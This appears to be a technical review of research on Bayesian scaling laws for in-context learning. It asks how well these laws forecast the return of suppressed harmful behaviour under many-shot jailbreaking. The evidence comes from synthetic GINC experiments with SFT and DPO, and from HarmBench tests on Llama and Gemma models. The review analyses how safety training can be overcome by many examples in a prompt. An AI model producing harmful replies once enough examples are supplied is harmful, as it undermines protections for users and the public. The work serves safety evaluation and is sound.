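$$p(n)\approx P_-+(P_+-P_-)\frac{\rho_+}{\rho_-}\,e^{dn}.$$

Early data can determine only three quantities in this expression: the starting level $P_-$, the growth rate $d$ and the product in front of the exponential. But the law has four unknowns, since $\rho_-$ is $1-\rho_+$. So a lower plateau with a higher prior and a higher $K$ produces the same early curve.

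The next table compares two imaginary models that both have $P_-=0.1$. The first has $P_+=0.9$, a prior of 0.001 and $K=0.05$. The second has $P_+=0.4$, a prior of 0.00266 and $K=0.079$.

| Examples | Plateau at 90% | Plateau at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 30 | 12.1% | 12.0% |
| 40 | 16.0% | 15.3% |
| 63 | 50.3% | 31.9% |
| 100 | 88.7% | 39.8% |

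Up to 30 examples, the two curves are practically the same. Even at 40, an evaluator would need to sample about 12,000 replies to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. By 100 examples, one model shows the behaviour in nearly 90% of replies, while the other will never reach 50%, however many examples it is given.

If the law is right and a crossover happens, the same early data narrow down when it happens. The crossover comes at 62 examples if the plateau is 100%, at 71 if it is 60%, and at 77 if it is 55%. If the plateau is 50% or below, there is no crossover. The evaluator can therefore predict when the behaviour would return much better than whether it will return at all. The evaluator can begin to estimate the plateau only as the curve approaches the halfway point between $P_-$ and $P_+$, where it stops accelerating. For a plateau of 90%, that halfway point is the crossover itself.

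Low plateaus also occur in practice. Xhonneux et al. (2024), in *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?*, found that the probability of harmful outputs from Llama models rose with the number of examples and then levelled off. They concluded that these models were safe even with very many examples. Arora and colleagues fitted a $P_+$ of 0.39 to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on harmful requests, which under their law rules out a crossover. But they scored only one fixed opening phrase, which can understate how often the model complies.

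The NLL formulas have a similar problem. Well below $n_c$, the bounded power law is nearly a straight line, $L\approx E+A-(A\alpha/n_c)\,n$. The formula has four parameters but a line has only two, so data from this region can't separate the floor $E$ from the height $A$, or the exponent $\alpha$ from $n_c$. The plain power law has one parameter fewer because it has no flat start, but its floor is still mostly a guess until the curve begins to level off.

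### How much delay a lower prior buys

When $P_+$ and $P_-$ are equally far from 50%, the behaviour reaches 50% exactly when the two tasks have equal weight. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossover point:

$$n^*=\frac{\ln(\rho_-/\rho_+)}{K\ln(P_+/P_-)}.$$

In a hypothetical model with $P_+=0.9$, $P_-=0.1$ and $K=0.05$, each example adds about 0.11 to the log-odds. A prior of 0.001 puts the crossover at about 63 examples, and a prior of 0.0001 puts it at about 84. Each time the developer cuts the prior tenfold, the crossover therefore comes only about 21 examples later, the same logarithmic effect as in the mixture theory.

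Changing $K$ moves the crossover far more than changing the prior does. If training halved $K$ to 0.025, the crossover would move from 63 to 126 examples, about as far as cutting the prior a thousandfold would move it. A small error in estimating $K$ can therefore matter more than a large error in the prior, so an evaluator with a limited budget should spend it on measuring how fast the curve rises.

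In this case, an evaluator can learn almost nothing about the prior from a test without examples. The probability of the behaviour at $n=0$ is 10.08% with the higher prior and 10.01% with the lower one, because nearly all of it comes from the refusing task's $P_-$. The rate of harmful replies to a request without examples therefore differs from the prior in the law, and using it as the prior can give a badly wrong crossover.

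If $P_+$ and $P_-$ are not symmetric around 50%, the numerator gains a second term, $\ln\frac{0.5-P_-}{P_+-0.5}$. This term grows without limit as $P_+$ falls towards 0.5. With the prior at 0.001 and $K$ at 0.05, lowering $P_+$ from 0.9 to 0.55 moves the crossover from 63 to about 105 examples.

### Fitting the curves and scoring the fit

All four formulas contain powers, and a computer that evaluates them directly soon meets numbers too large or too small to represent. For instance, $0.001^{200}$ rounds to zero in ordinary arithmetic, and if both terms in the denominator of the Bayesian law round to zero, the fit fails. Arora and colleagues avoid this by storing most parameters as logarithms and adding the terms with a routine called log-sum-exp, which never forms the tiny numbers themselves. The Bayesian law then becomes an expression for the NLL:

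$$L(n)=-\ln\sum_m e^{(Kn+1)\ln P_m+\ln\rho_m}+\ln\sum_m e^{Kn\ln P_m+\ln\rho_m}.$$

They also force each task to give its own examples a higher probability than examples from other tasks, which makes the fit slightly worse but the parameters easier to interpret. Predictions from the Bayesian law always stay between $P_-$ and $P_+$, whereas the plain power law, as printed, can have a negative floor and so predict a negative NLL, which means a probability above 100%.

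They fitted each formula by minimising the sum of squared errors. They first tried Adam, the usual optimiser for training neural networks, but the results were noisy and some formulas, especially the logistic, fitted clearly worse than they should have. They switched to L-BFGS, which uses the last several gradients to estimate the curvature of the error surface and choose better step sizes. They ran it for 100 rounds on the full data and kept the parameters with the lowest loss. The poor results with Adam show that a formula can look worse than its rivals because it was badly optimised.

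Minimising squared error on the NLL gives a different curve from minimising it on the probability, and Arora and colleagues don't specify which they did. If the true probability is 0.1% and the formula gives 1%, the error is 2.3 in NLL but only 0.009 in probability. A fit to the probability therefore mostly ignores the early part of the curve, where the behaviour is rare, while a fit to the NLL gives it weight.

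They are explicit about the score, which is the *normalised root mean squared error* (NRMSE) on raw probabilities. For measured values $y_i$ and predictions $\hat y_i$ at $N$ points,

$$\text{NRMSE}=\frac{\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}}{\frac1N\sum_i y_i}.$$

An NRMSE of 0.05 on a curve with an average probability of 60% means a typical error of three percentage points. Dividing the error by the mean allows comparisons between data sets, but the same absolute error gives a much larger NRMSE when the behaviour is rare throughout.

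A less useful forecast can have a better NRMSE. Suppose the measured probabilities at four prompt lengths are 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. One formula predicts 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, and another predicts 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 45%. The first formula's predictions are ten times too high at the first length and five times too high at the second, yet its NRMSE is 0.13, better than the other's 0.16. The second forecast is more useful to someone who wants early warning of a rare behaviour. An evaluator should therefore report the error in NLL, or the error in the predicted crossover, alongside the NRMSE.

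### Are language models Bayesian learners?

We would have more reason to trust the Bayesian law's extrapolations if language models updated their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. The main theoretical argument that they do comes from Xie and colleagues, who proved that a model which has learned its pretraining distribution perfectly will, given enough examples, settle on the concept the examples share.

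The proof assumes that the pretraining documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit tokens. The shared concept must be one of those that generated the documents. It must also be distinguishable, meaning that each example provides more information about the concept than the model loses because a list of unrelated examples doesn't look like a normal document.

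Even when its conditions hold, the theorem covers only which answer is most likely as the number of examples goes to infinity. It doesn't give the probability after 50 examples, which a forecaster needs. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) also stresses that the result doesn't extend to arbitrary natural-language prompts, though it accepts that small transformers can closely approximate Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks.

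*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a consequence of Bayes' theorem called the martingale property. For example, a model might see 50 flips of a biased coin and give heads a 60% chance on the next one. It then invents 25 more flips and gives a new chance of heads, and this is repeated many times from the same 50 flips. The invented flips contain no new information about the coin, so if the model is Bayesian, its new answers must still average 60%.

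Most models passed when they generated 25 coin flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures became more frequent with 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a simple medical task written in words. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. They suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the larger GPT-3 on the coin flips. This matters here because a suppressed behaviour is by definition one that further training has changed.

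It is less clear how much this damages the scaling law. In many-shot tests the evaluator writes all of the examples, so errors can't build up from a model generating its own data. Their measurements of uncertainty are more relevant. They compared how fast each model's uncertainty shrank as it saw more flips with the rates under ordinary Bayesian updating and *fractional* updating, in which each observation counts as only a fixed fraction of one. The coefficient $K$ is such a fraction. But the uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 shrank at a slower rate than under Bayesian updating, which a constant fraction can't reproduce.

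Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that the models they tested started with a strong bias towards heads but then updated roughly as Bayes' theorem requires, so most of the error came from poor priors. However, the best match was a version of Bayesian updating that discounts older flips. Each new flip multiplied the weight of earlier flips by 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version.

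Discounting of this kind would undermine the law. With a discount factor of 0.88, all past examples together count for at most about 8 recent ones, and with 0.47, about 2. If the same discounting applied to a suppressed behaviour with 0.11 of evidence per example, the total would never exceed 1. Overcoming a prior of 0.001 requires 6.9, so the curve would flatten long before the crossover. The experiment may exaggerate the effect, though, because Gupta and colleagues switched the coin's bias halfway through the sequence, and a good Bayesian who suspected such a change would discount old flips too. Claude 2.0's harmful replies also rose steadily up to 205 examples, which doesn't look like the result of remembering only about 8.

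The order of the examples is another point of dispute. It doesn't affect an exact Bayesian's predictions when the examples are independent, but it does affect a language model's. Xie and colleagues saw this even in small models trained on their own synthetic data. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian prediction and measure how much worse the models' predictions are. After 256 coin flips, the predictions of Qwen2.5 14B, mixed with a 1% allowance for random guessing, were only 0.011 bits worse per flip than a Bayesian's. They also prove that averaging predictions over different orders reduces the loss or leaves it unchanged. Evaluators can use this by shuffling the examples in each prompt.

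A loss of 0.011 bits still allows a large relative error in the probability of a rare behaviour. If the correct probability is 0.1% and the model gives 1%, the loss is only about 0.01 bits. A model could therefore be almost perfectly Bayesian by this measure and still show a rare behaviour ten times as often as Bayes' theorem predicts.

Model size seems to matter too. *BayesBench* (2026) showed models 100 coin flips one at a time. Their predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50% and larger ones frequently became overconfident. If suppressed behaviours follow the same pattern, a $K$ fitted on a small model will be too low for a large one, as with the exponents in Anthropic's power laws.

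The newest evidence comes from models that reason before they answer. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models the full probabilities of an invented protein-classification problem and asked them to state their beliefs after each experiment. Without reasoning, the models were far from the correct answers. With reasoning switched on, recent open models came close to the exact answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle problems with no exact solution once it could run code. This shows that models can carry out Bayesian calculations when asked. It is weak evidence on whether examples of bad behaviour shift a model's next token by Bayes' rule. A model that reasons about a suspicious prompt might well ignore the examples altogether.

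*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) attributes the limits on a model's performance partly to Bayesian uncertainty about the task in the prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives a Bayesian account meant for large models in practical settings. A forecaster may not need to know whether language models are exactly Bayesian. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), a Bayesian model can be useful for a system that is only roughly Bayesian, partly because it's valuable to know where the two differ.

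Arora and colleagues likewise regard their results as compatible with a Bayesian reading but don't claim to have proved it, because formulas with no Bayesian content fit the curves equally well. The same caution applies to the names of the parameters. Suppose safety training lowers the fitted $\rho_+$ and leaves $P_+$ and $K$ alone. Under the Bayesian law, this is a change in the model's expectations with its ability intact. Under a power law fitted to the same data, it is a higher intercept, which implies nothing about abilities. Deciding between these interpretations requires data for which the true priors are known, and so far such data exist only for small models trained on synthetic text.

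## Running the small synthetic experiment

Arora and colleagues tried the four formulas on small models they trained from scratch on artificial text. They knew which tasks the text contained and how common each was, so they could compare the fitted priors with the true ones. Each experiment needed only a single graphics card.

### Five sources of artificial text

The text comes from GINC, the Generative In-Context learning dataset, which Xie and colleagues built to accompany their theory. Each document is a long string of meaningless tokens, such as "aw", generated by one of five *hidden Markov models*. At each step, the Markov model produces a token based on its unseen state, then changes state with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

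In GINC, the state is a cell in a table with ten rows and ten columns. Each row stands for an entity, such as a person, and each column for a property, such as a name or nationality. For example, one row might contain "Darwin, English, biology" and another "Mozart, Austrian, music". The process prints the token in its current cell, then moves to the next cell. It stays in the same row at least 90% of the time but changes columns often, so it usually prints several facts about Darwin before any about Mozart.

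All five sources use the same table and the same rule for changing rows, but they tend to visit the columns in different orders. One source might usually go from name to nationality, and another from name to field. After the examples "Darwin English" and "Mozart Austrian", "Curie" should be followed by "Polish". After "Darwin biology" and "Mozart music", it should be followed by "physics". A model therefore has to infer the source from the examples. It also has to infer which cell a token comes from, because the table has 90 ordinary cells but the vocabulary has only 50 tokens, so the same token often appears in several cells.

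Xie and colleagues checked that the mixture of sources matters. Models trained on a single source didn't improve with more examples, and neither did models trained on text with random transitions. Models trained on all five sources failed when the prompt came from a new one. In-context learning in GINC thus seems to consist of choosing among sources seen in training. The Bayesian law assumes the same thing, which gives it an advantage here that it may not have on real text.

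Another of their results would be a problem for all four formulas. In a version of GINC whose 12 sources were more predictable, accuracy was worse with a few examples than with none, then recovered as more were added. They suspect the unfamiliar prompt format made the task harder for the model. When fitted to a behaviour that examples bring back, each formula can only rise as examples are added, so an evaluator who measured only the dip could not use any of them to forecast the recovery.

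### Training the models

Arora and colleagues used the GPT-2 architecture with 1 to 16 layers. All five sources were equally common in the training text, so each had a true prior of 20%.

In the main experiment, every model got the same amount of compute, so smaller models trained for more steps. As a control, the team also trained every model for the same number of steps, as Xie and colleagues had done. The table gives the validation loss, which is the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token on text held out from training.

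| Layers | Parameters | Loss, equal compute | Loss, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 million | 1.480 | 1.826 |
| 2 | 15.0 million | 1.348 | 1.854 |
| 3 | 22.1 million | 1.341 | 1.382 |
| 4 | 29.2 million | 1.333 | 1.355 |
| 8 | 57.5 million | 1.330 | 1.336 |
| 12 | 85.9 million | 1.330 | 1.332 |
| 16 | 114.2 million | 1.330 | 1.332 |

Only models with at least three layers learned from examples in the prompt (in-context learning), so the results below leave out the two smallest. A low loss doesn't guarantee good in-context learning. Xie and colleagues also trained an LSTM, an older type of network, with 28 million parameters. Its loss was slightly higher than that of their larger, 16-layer GPT-2 model (1.35 against 1.33). But when prompts contained 64 examples, the LSTM answered 96% correctly, compared with 85% for the GPT-2 model.

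To measure a curve, Arora and colleagues filled a prompt with examples from one source, each 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens long, with a separator between them. They recorded the probability the model gave to the correct last token of each example. They then fitted each formula to the curves for all five sources.

### Forecasts before any suppression

The next table gives the normalised root mean squared error (NRMSE) with equal compute, before the team suppressed anything.

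| Formula | In-sample fit | Extrapolation from first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian law | 0.0279 | 0.049 |
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.062 |
| Logistic in log n | 0.0268 | 0.081 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.114 |

The in-sample errors are so close that they give an evaluator almost no reason to prefer one formula. The small differences are also misleading, because the Bayesian law fitted worst but extrapolated best, by a statistically significant margin. The in-sample errors also suggest how much of the remaining error is scatter that no smooth curve could remove. The Bayesian forecast had an error of 0.049, compared with roughly 0.027 for a fit to the whole curve, so it was fairly close to the best possible.

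The formulas rank this way in large part because the first 5% of the curve contains so few points. A prompt that fills the 1,024-token window holds about 93 ten-token examples, so 5% of the curve is about five points per source. The bounded and logistic formulas have four parameters per source and the power law has three. The bounded power law can match the plain one almost exactly if its bend comes very early, so it could in principle have forecast equally well, but its extra parameter made its forecasts worse.

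The same problem explains why the untied Bayesian law extrapolated worst of all, with an error of 0.182. It has 31 parameters, but five points from each of five sources gave only 25 points to fit. In the equal-steps control, fitting the law to more of the curve sometimes made its forecasts worse. For the three-layer model, its error rose from 0.106 to 0.311 when the share of the curve used for fitting went from 5% to 10%. An evaluator can treat this as a warning sign, because a sound formula's forecasts should usually improve with more data.

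The Bayesian law's advantage was largest with small models and very short prompts. The results of the equal-steps control show how this advantage changed with model size and with the share of the curve used for fitting. Each cell gives the Bayesian law's error, followed by the power law's error.

| Layers | First 5% | First 10% | First 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.047 / 0.125 | 0.045 / 0.080 | 0.045 / 0.056 |
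| 4 | 0.061 / 0.084 | 0.050 / 0.079 | 0.044 / 0.055 |
| 8 | 0.047 / 0.052 | 0.037 / 0.040 | 0.035 / 0.029 |
| 12 | 0.041 / 0.052 | 0.035 / 0.041 | 0.028 / 0.029 |
| 16 | 0.042 / 0.054 | 0.037 / 0.043 | 0.029 / 0.031 |

For models with eight or more layers, the gap was small with 10% of the curve and had practically disappeared with 20%. At eight layers, the Bayesian law lost to the bounded power law at 10% and to the power law at 20%. With half of the curve, all four formulas were within 0.002 of each other at every size. So for the models most like those an evaluator cares about, running a somewhat longer test helped more than choosing the right formula.

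The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as they should be, and were closer to equal with longer examples. The efficiency coefficient $K$, which scales how much each example counts as evidence, was higher for longer examples and tended to rise with the number of layers. This supports reading $K$ as a measure of how fast a model learns from its prompt.

But the check on the priors is weak, because a fit that tended to return equal priors regardless of the data would also have passed it. A forecaster needs to know whether the fit can recover a very small prior, since training is supposed to produce one. Someone could test this by generating GINC text in which one source makes up, say, 0.1% of the documents.

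### Suppressing four sources with SFT

To imitate safety training, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned each model on text from only one of the five sources. That source represents the wanted behaviour, and the other four represent the suppressed ones. They tried several amounts of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), from 50 to 5,000 examples. After each amount, they filled prompts with examples from each source and fitted the formulas again.

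Small doses mainly changed the Bayesian law's prior, which shifted abruptly towards the favoured source once the dose passed a threshold. The *in-distribution probability*, the plateau of a source's curve, changed much less. It measures how well the model can still predict the source's output, and as long as it stays high, SFT only delays the source's return.

Larger doses also lowered the plateaus of the suppressed sources, so more examples could no longer fully restore the behaviour. Changing either the prior or the plateaus took a larger dose in larger models. If this holds for real models, a developer who reuses a small model's dose of safety training on a large one may change only the prior.

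The conclusion about large doses is less secure than the one about small doses. In the hypothetical model of the previous section, where each example added 0.11 to the log-odds, 93 examples add about 10, enough to overcome prior odds of about 1 in 27,000. If SFT had pushed the prior below this, the curve would stay flat to the end of the context window even if the model retained the source, so the fit couldn't distinguish a tiny prior from a lost source. Briefly retraining the model on the suppressed source would help, because a retained source should come back quickly.

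All the formulas fitted less well as the dose rose. Averaged over the doses, their in-sample error with equal compute was 0.068 to 0.070, compared with about 0.027 before SFT. The next table shows the Bayesian law's errors by dose in the equal-steps control.

| Layers | 50 examples | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.096 | 0.105 | 0.108 | 0.110 | 0.113 |
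| 8 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.096 | 0.110 | 0.114 |
| 16 | 0.031 | 0.040 | 0.051 | 0.081 | 0.108 | 0.114 |

The eight-layer model needed 1,000 examples to reach the error that the three-layer model reached with 250. This is only indirect evidence about suppression, but it fits the finding that larger models need a higher dose.

At 2,500 examples and above, the errors of all four formulas agree to within about 0.001. Formulas this different agree so closely mainly when they all fit nearly the same curve, probably a flat one, and the remaining error is scatter around it. The same scatter produces a larger NRMSE once SFT has made four of the five sources less likely. We therefore can't conclude from these errors that the formulas have the wrong shape for suppressed behaviours.

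A more serious gap is that Arora and colleagues tested extrapolation only on models in which they had suppressed nothing. After SFT and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), they fitted each formula to the whole curve and scored it on the same curve, so all the errors reported after suppression are in-sample. According to the paper's abstract, the Bayesian laws accurately predict when a suppressed behaviour will re-emerge, but nobody has yet made such a forecast on synthetic data using only the start of a curve.

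That forecast would probably be much harder than the one the team tested. In a model with nothing suppressed, each source starts with a prior of 20%, so its curve starts to rise with the first few examples. In the two-task law with $P_+=0.9$, $P_-=0.1$ and $K=0.05$, the first five examples raise the probability from 26% to 34% if the prior is 20%. If the prior is 0.1%, they raise it from 10.08% to 10.14%, which an evaluator could not distinguish from a flat line. The success with 5% of the curve may therefore not carry over to a suppressed behaviour. The team has already measured the curves after SFT, so they could test this by refitting the curves using only their early points.

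### Why DPO damaged the favoured source too

The DPO experiment used the same doses. The preferred sequences came from the favoured source and the rejected ones from the other four. The prompt was only the start-of-document marker.

DPO needed very little data to suppress the four sources so thoroughly that examples in the prompt couldn't bring them back. Larger models needed slightly more data, though size mattered less than with SFT. But with enough DPO, the probability of the favoured source's tokens also fell, and eventually the in-context learning curve collapsed. DPO thus changed more of what the model had learned than SFT did, including what the training was meant to favour.

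The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the two sequences' log-probabilities. Suppose one update raises the log-probability of the preferred sequence by 1 and lowers that of the rejected one by 2, which widens the gap by 3. Another update lowers the log-probability of the preferred sequence by 3 and that of the rejected one by 10, which widens the gap by 7. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss is 0.55 after the first update and 0.40 after the second, even though the second makes the preferred sequence 20 times less likely.

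Researchers call this fall in the preferred answer's probability *likelihood displacement*, and they don't agree on its cause. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several proposed explanations, including limited model capacity and the state of the model before DPO. The most common explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers are too similar. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) supports this explanation with theory and experiments. When the researchers trained a model to refuse unsafe prompts, pairs with similar answers could shift probability from refusals to answers with the opposite meaning. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers from the data prevented this.

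GINC looks like a bad case for DPO by this account. The favoured source and the other four use the same table of tokens and the same rule for changing rows, so preferred and rejected sequences have much in common. Making a rejected sequence less likely will also tend to lower the probability of what they share. A refusal and a harmful answer usually differ more in wording than two GINC sequences do, so DPO might do less damage to refusals in real models. Arora and colleagues didn't test this by varying how similar the sources were.

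The *squeezing effect* described in the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) could also explain how the damage grew with the dose. When training pushes down an answer that is already very unlikely, the probability of most other answers falls too and shifts to the answer that was already most likely. In GINC, the rejected sequences are quite likely at first because the model learned all five sources equally well. Once DPO has suppressed them, further training pushes down sequences that are already improbable, which is when squeezing should be strongest.

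Preferred answers that become less likely early in training usually continue to do so. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first pass through the data also became less likely in each of the next three. With a modified loss that pulls such answers back towards their original probability, the figure was 4.21%. If GINC models behave similarly, a developer who sees the favoured behaviour weaken at a small dose should expect a larger dose to weaken it further.

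*Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirms by experiment that when the preferred and rejected answers both become less likely, probability moves to outputs unlike anything in the training data. In GINC, these outputs would be sequences that none of the five sources is likely to produce. The Bayesian law's fixed list of tasks would then be the wrong set of alternatives. The other formulas make no assumption about tasks, but they still need a curve that changes smoothly as examples are added.

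With equal compute, the formulas' average in-sample error after DPO was 0.083 to 0.085, higher than after SFT for every formula. At the largest dose, the Bayesian law's error was between 0.10 and 0.14, depending on model size.

A developer may be able to avoid the damage by adding an SFT term to the DPO loss to reward the preferred answer directly. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that with this term, the preferred answers stayed almost as likely as before, while the rejected ones became far less likely. The model still got worse at some tasks outside the training data, and the experiment had no comparison run without the SFT term. Nobody seems to have measured in-context learning curves after this kind of training, so it isn't known whether they would be easier to fit.

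### How much of the size effect was undertraining

Arora and colleagues conclude that the equal-steps control overstates the effects of model size on both SFT and DPO. Large models learn more from each step, so with the same number of steps the small ones hadn't finished learning GINC. The three-layer model's loss was 1.382, compared with 1.341 when it got as much compute as the others. A model that has learned the sources poorly is also easier to train away from them.

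Undertraining doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. The 12-layer and 16-layer models had the same validation loss in the control, 1.332, so by that measure they were equally well trained. Yet after 1,000 SFT examples, the Bayesian law's error was 0.096 for the 12-layer model and 0.081 for the 16-layer one. The difference is small and comes from only two sizes, so it isn't enough to extrapolate to models a thousand times larger.

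The same problem affects earlier work with GINC. Xie and colleagues reported that in-context accuracy rose from 60% with 4 layers to 81% with 12 and 85% with 16. They trained each model for five passes through the data, and the four-layer model's loss was much higher than the others' (1.50 against 1.33). *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* (2025) also used a four-layer model on GINC, but trained it for 20 passes. The 12-layer and 16-layer models had equal loss, so the difference between their accuracies is better evidence for an effect of size, but the 95% intervals overlap.

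Undertrained models also made the Bayesian law look better. This table compares extrapolation from the first 5% of the curve in the two runs.

| Formula | Equal compute | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian law | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| Power law | 0.062 | 0.073 |
| Logistic in log n | 0.081 | 0.100 |
| Bounded power law | 0.114 | 0.157 |

The Bayesian law did about equally well in both versions, while the other laws did worse with equal steps. An evaluator who ran only the equal-steps version would greatly overestimate the Bayesian law's lead over the power law in properly trained models.

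After DPO, none of the formulas fit the equal-steps curves. Their average NRMSE ranged from about 27,000 for the bounded power law to 197,000 for the Bayesian law. NRMSE can be this large when the measured probabilities are tiny. For example, if a formula misses by 0.3 percentage points and the average probability is one in ten million, the NRMSE is 30,000.

Nearly all of the Bayesian law's average error comes from the 16-layer model at a dose of 2,500 examples, where its error was 5.9 million, so the averages don't show that it was the worst choice. The results by dose are more informative. With 50 examples of DPO, errors were between 0.05 and 0.07 for every formula and model. With 500, most were far higher, and at several sizes all four formulas had the same error to three decimal places, which again suggests that the choice of formula wasn't the problem. Errors became large at a higher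 dose for the 16-layer model. At 1,000 examples they were between 0.4 and 0.7, while those for the smaller models were all above 6.

Undertraining can't account for this collapse either. The 16-layer model reached almost the same loss in both runs, 1.332 in one and 1.330 in the other. Yet after 5,000 examples of DPO, the Bayesian law's error on this model was about 1,100 in the run with equal steps and 0.12 in the run with equal compute. Something else probably differed between the runs, perhaps the DPO settings. Until someone identifies it, an evaluator can't know whether to expect a similar collapse in another model trained with DPO.

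## Carrying the law to large instruction-tuned models

Arora and colleagues had "no guarantees that findings on our toy model transfer to the real world", so they also tested the four formulas on released models. They fitted each formula separately to every large model's whole curve, which is an easier test than using the small models to predict a large one. The results show how well the formulas describe real models, but give much less evidence about how well they forecast them.

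### Seven models and six data sets

The team tested three instruction-tuned models from Google's Gemma family (two with 2 billion parameters and one with 7 billion) and four from Meta's Llama family (1, 3, 8 and 405 billion). For each model and data set, they wrote 50 prompts with as many examples as would fit within a limit of 4,000 to about 8,000 tokens. A prompt of 8,000 tokens nearly fills the Gemma models' context window. The Llama models accept around 128,000 tokens, so the test covers only the first part of the context a user could fill.

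Two of the data sets measure ability. CREAK has true-or-false statements about well-known things, and LogiQA has multiple-choice logic questions. Three are yes/no personality tests of whether the model would say things typical of a Machiavellian, a narcissist or a psychopath. The sixth is the team's own many-shot jailbreaking set, which they built from HarmBench requests that safety-trained models are supposed to refuse.

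For the HarmBench set, a different model with no safety training wrote the compliant answers. The team made every answer start with the same short phrase and recorded only the probability of that phrase, because judging full replies with a classifier would have been expensive. The score therefore measures how likely the tested model is to begin with that phrase, which isn't its own wording.

The HarmBench curves also cover few examples. A harmful question and answer took about 340 tokens in Anthropic's experiment and about 125 in Ackerman and Panickssery's, so 8,000 tokens hold between about 24 and 64 examples. Claude 2.0 still gave harmless replies to most dangerous requests after 64 examples.

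### Accuracy by data set

The table gives the Bayesian law's normalised root mean squared error (NRMSE) for every model and data set.

| Model | HarmBench | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy | CREAK | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 1.206 | 0.095 | 0.096 | 0.082 | 0.136 | 0.124 |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 0.827 | 0.109 | 0.106 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.115 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.424 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.075 | 0.077 | 0.190 |
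| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.549 | 0.045 | 0.062 | 0.042 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.807 | 0.013 | 0.026 | 0.015 | 0.057 | 0.106 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.189 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.015 | 0.041 | 0.128 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.352 | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.115 |
| Mean | 0.622 | 0.054 | 0.061 | 0.048 | 0.070 | 0.122 |

The mean error over all 42 pairings is 0.163, but hardly any of them have an error close to that. HarmBench accounts for a sixth of the pairings and 64% of the total error. Without it, the mean would be 0.071.

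On the personality tests, the fit is excellent for the three larger Llama models and mediocre for the Gemma models. Size can't fully explain this difference, since the 1-billion-parameter Llama has lower errors than the 7-billion-parameter Gemma. On HarmBench, error shows no trend with size even within the Llama family, and the 405-billion-parameter model has almost twice the error of the 8-billion-parameter one.

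The other formulas did about as well, with mean errors of 0.160 for the logistic formula, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the plain power law. Most of the differences aren't statistically significant, but the one between the Bayesian law and the logistic formula is, and the Bayesian law has the higher mean error.

The Bayesian law's small lead over the two power laws comes from a single test. On HarmBench with Gemma 7B, its error was 0.42, against 0.58 for the bounded power law and 0.63 for the plain one. Averaged over the other 41 tests, the Bayesian and plain power laws tie at 0.156, and the bounded power law and the logistic formula are slightly better at about 0.153. The logistic formula did as well as the Bayesian law on the Gemma 7B test. One possible reason is that the curve rises late and steeply, a shape these two formulas can fit but the power laws can't.

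LogiQA provides little evidence about the shape of the curve. For Llama 3.1 8B, all four formulas have the same error to four decimal places, 0.1278. The curve is probably flat, as with the synthetic models after heavy fine-tuning.

### What an NRMSE of 1.2 means

An NRMSE of 1.206 means the typical error was about 20% larger than the average probability being predicted. That is an error of 0.12 percentage points if the average was 0.1%, or 24 points if it was 20%. The paper plots the curves but doesn't list their averages, so readers can't convert most of the errors into percentage points.

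Llama 3.1 8B is an exception, because the paper gives the plateau of its fitted HarmBench curve, 39%. The average along a rising curve should be no higher than its plateau, so an NRMSE of 0.189 means a typical error of at most about 7 percentage points. The fit is reasonable, and much better than it may seem when 0.189 is compared with the results for the personality tests.

The Gemma 2B forecast may still be better than predicting that the behaviour never happens, even though its NRMSE is above 1. A forecast of zero at every length scores 1 only if the measured probability is the same at every length, and higher otherwise. For example, it scores 2 if the measurements at four lengths are 0%, 0%, 0% and 0.4%. We'd therefore expect an NRMSE above 1 when the measured probability is near zero except at a few lengths, and the formula misses those higher points. All four formulas scored between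 1.21 and 1.23 on this test, so choosing a different one wouldn't have helped.

The same absolute error gives a higher NRMSE when the behaviour is rare, although Arora and colleagues describe NRMSE as comparable across models and data sets. The high HarmBench errors may therefore partly reflect successful safety training. They still matter, because an evaluator would want an early warning for exactly the kind of model whose harmful replies are rare, and can't get one from a formula that is wrong by more than the average probability.

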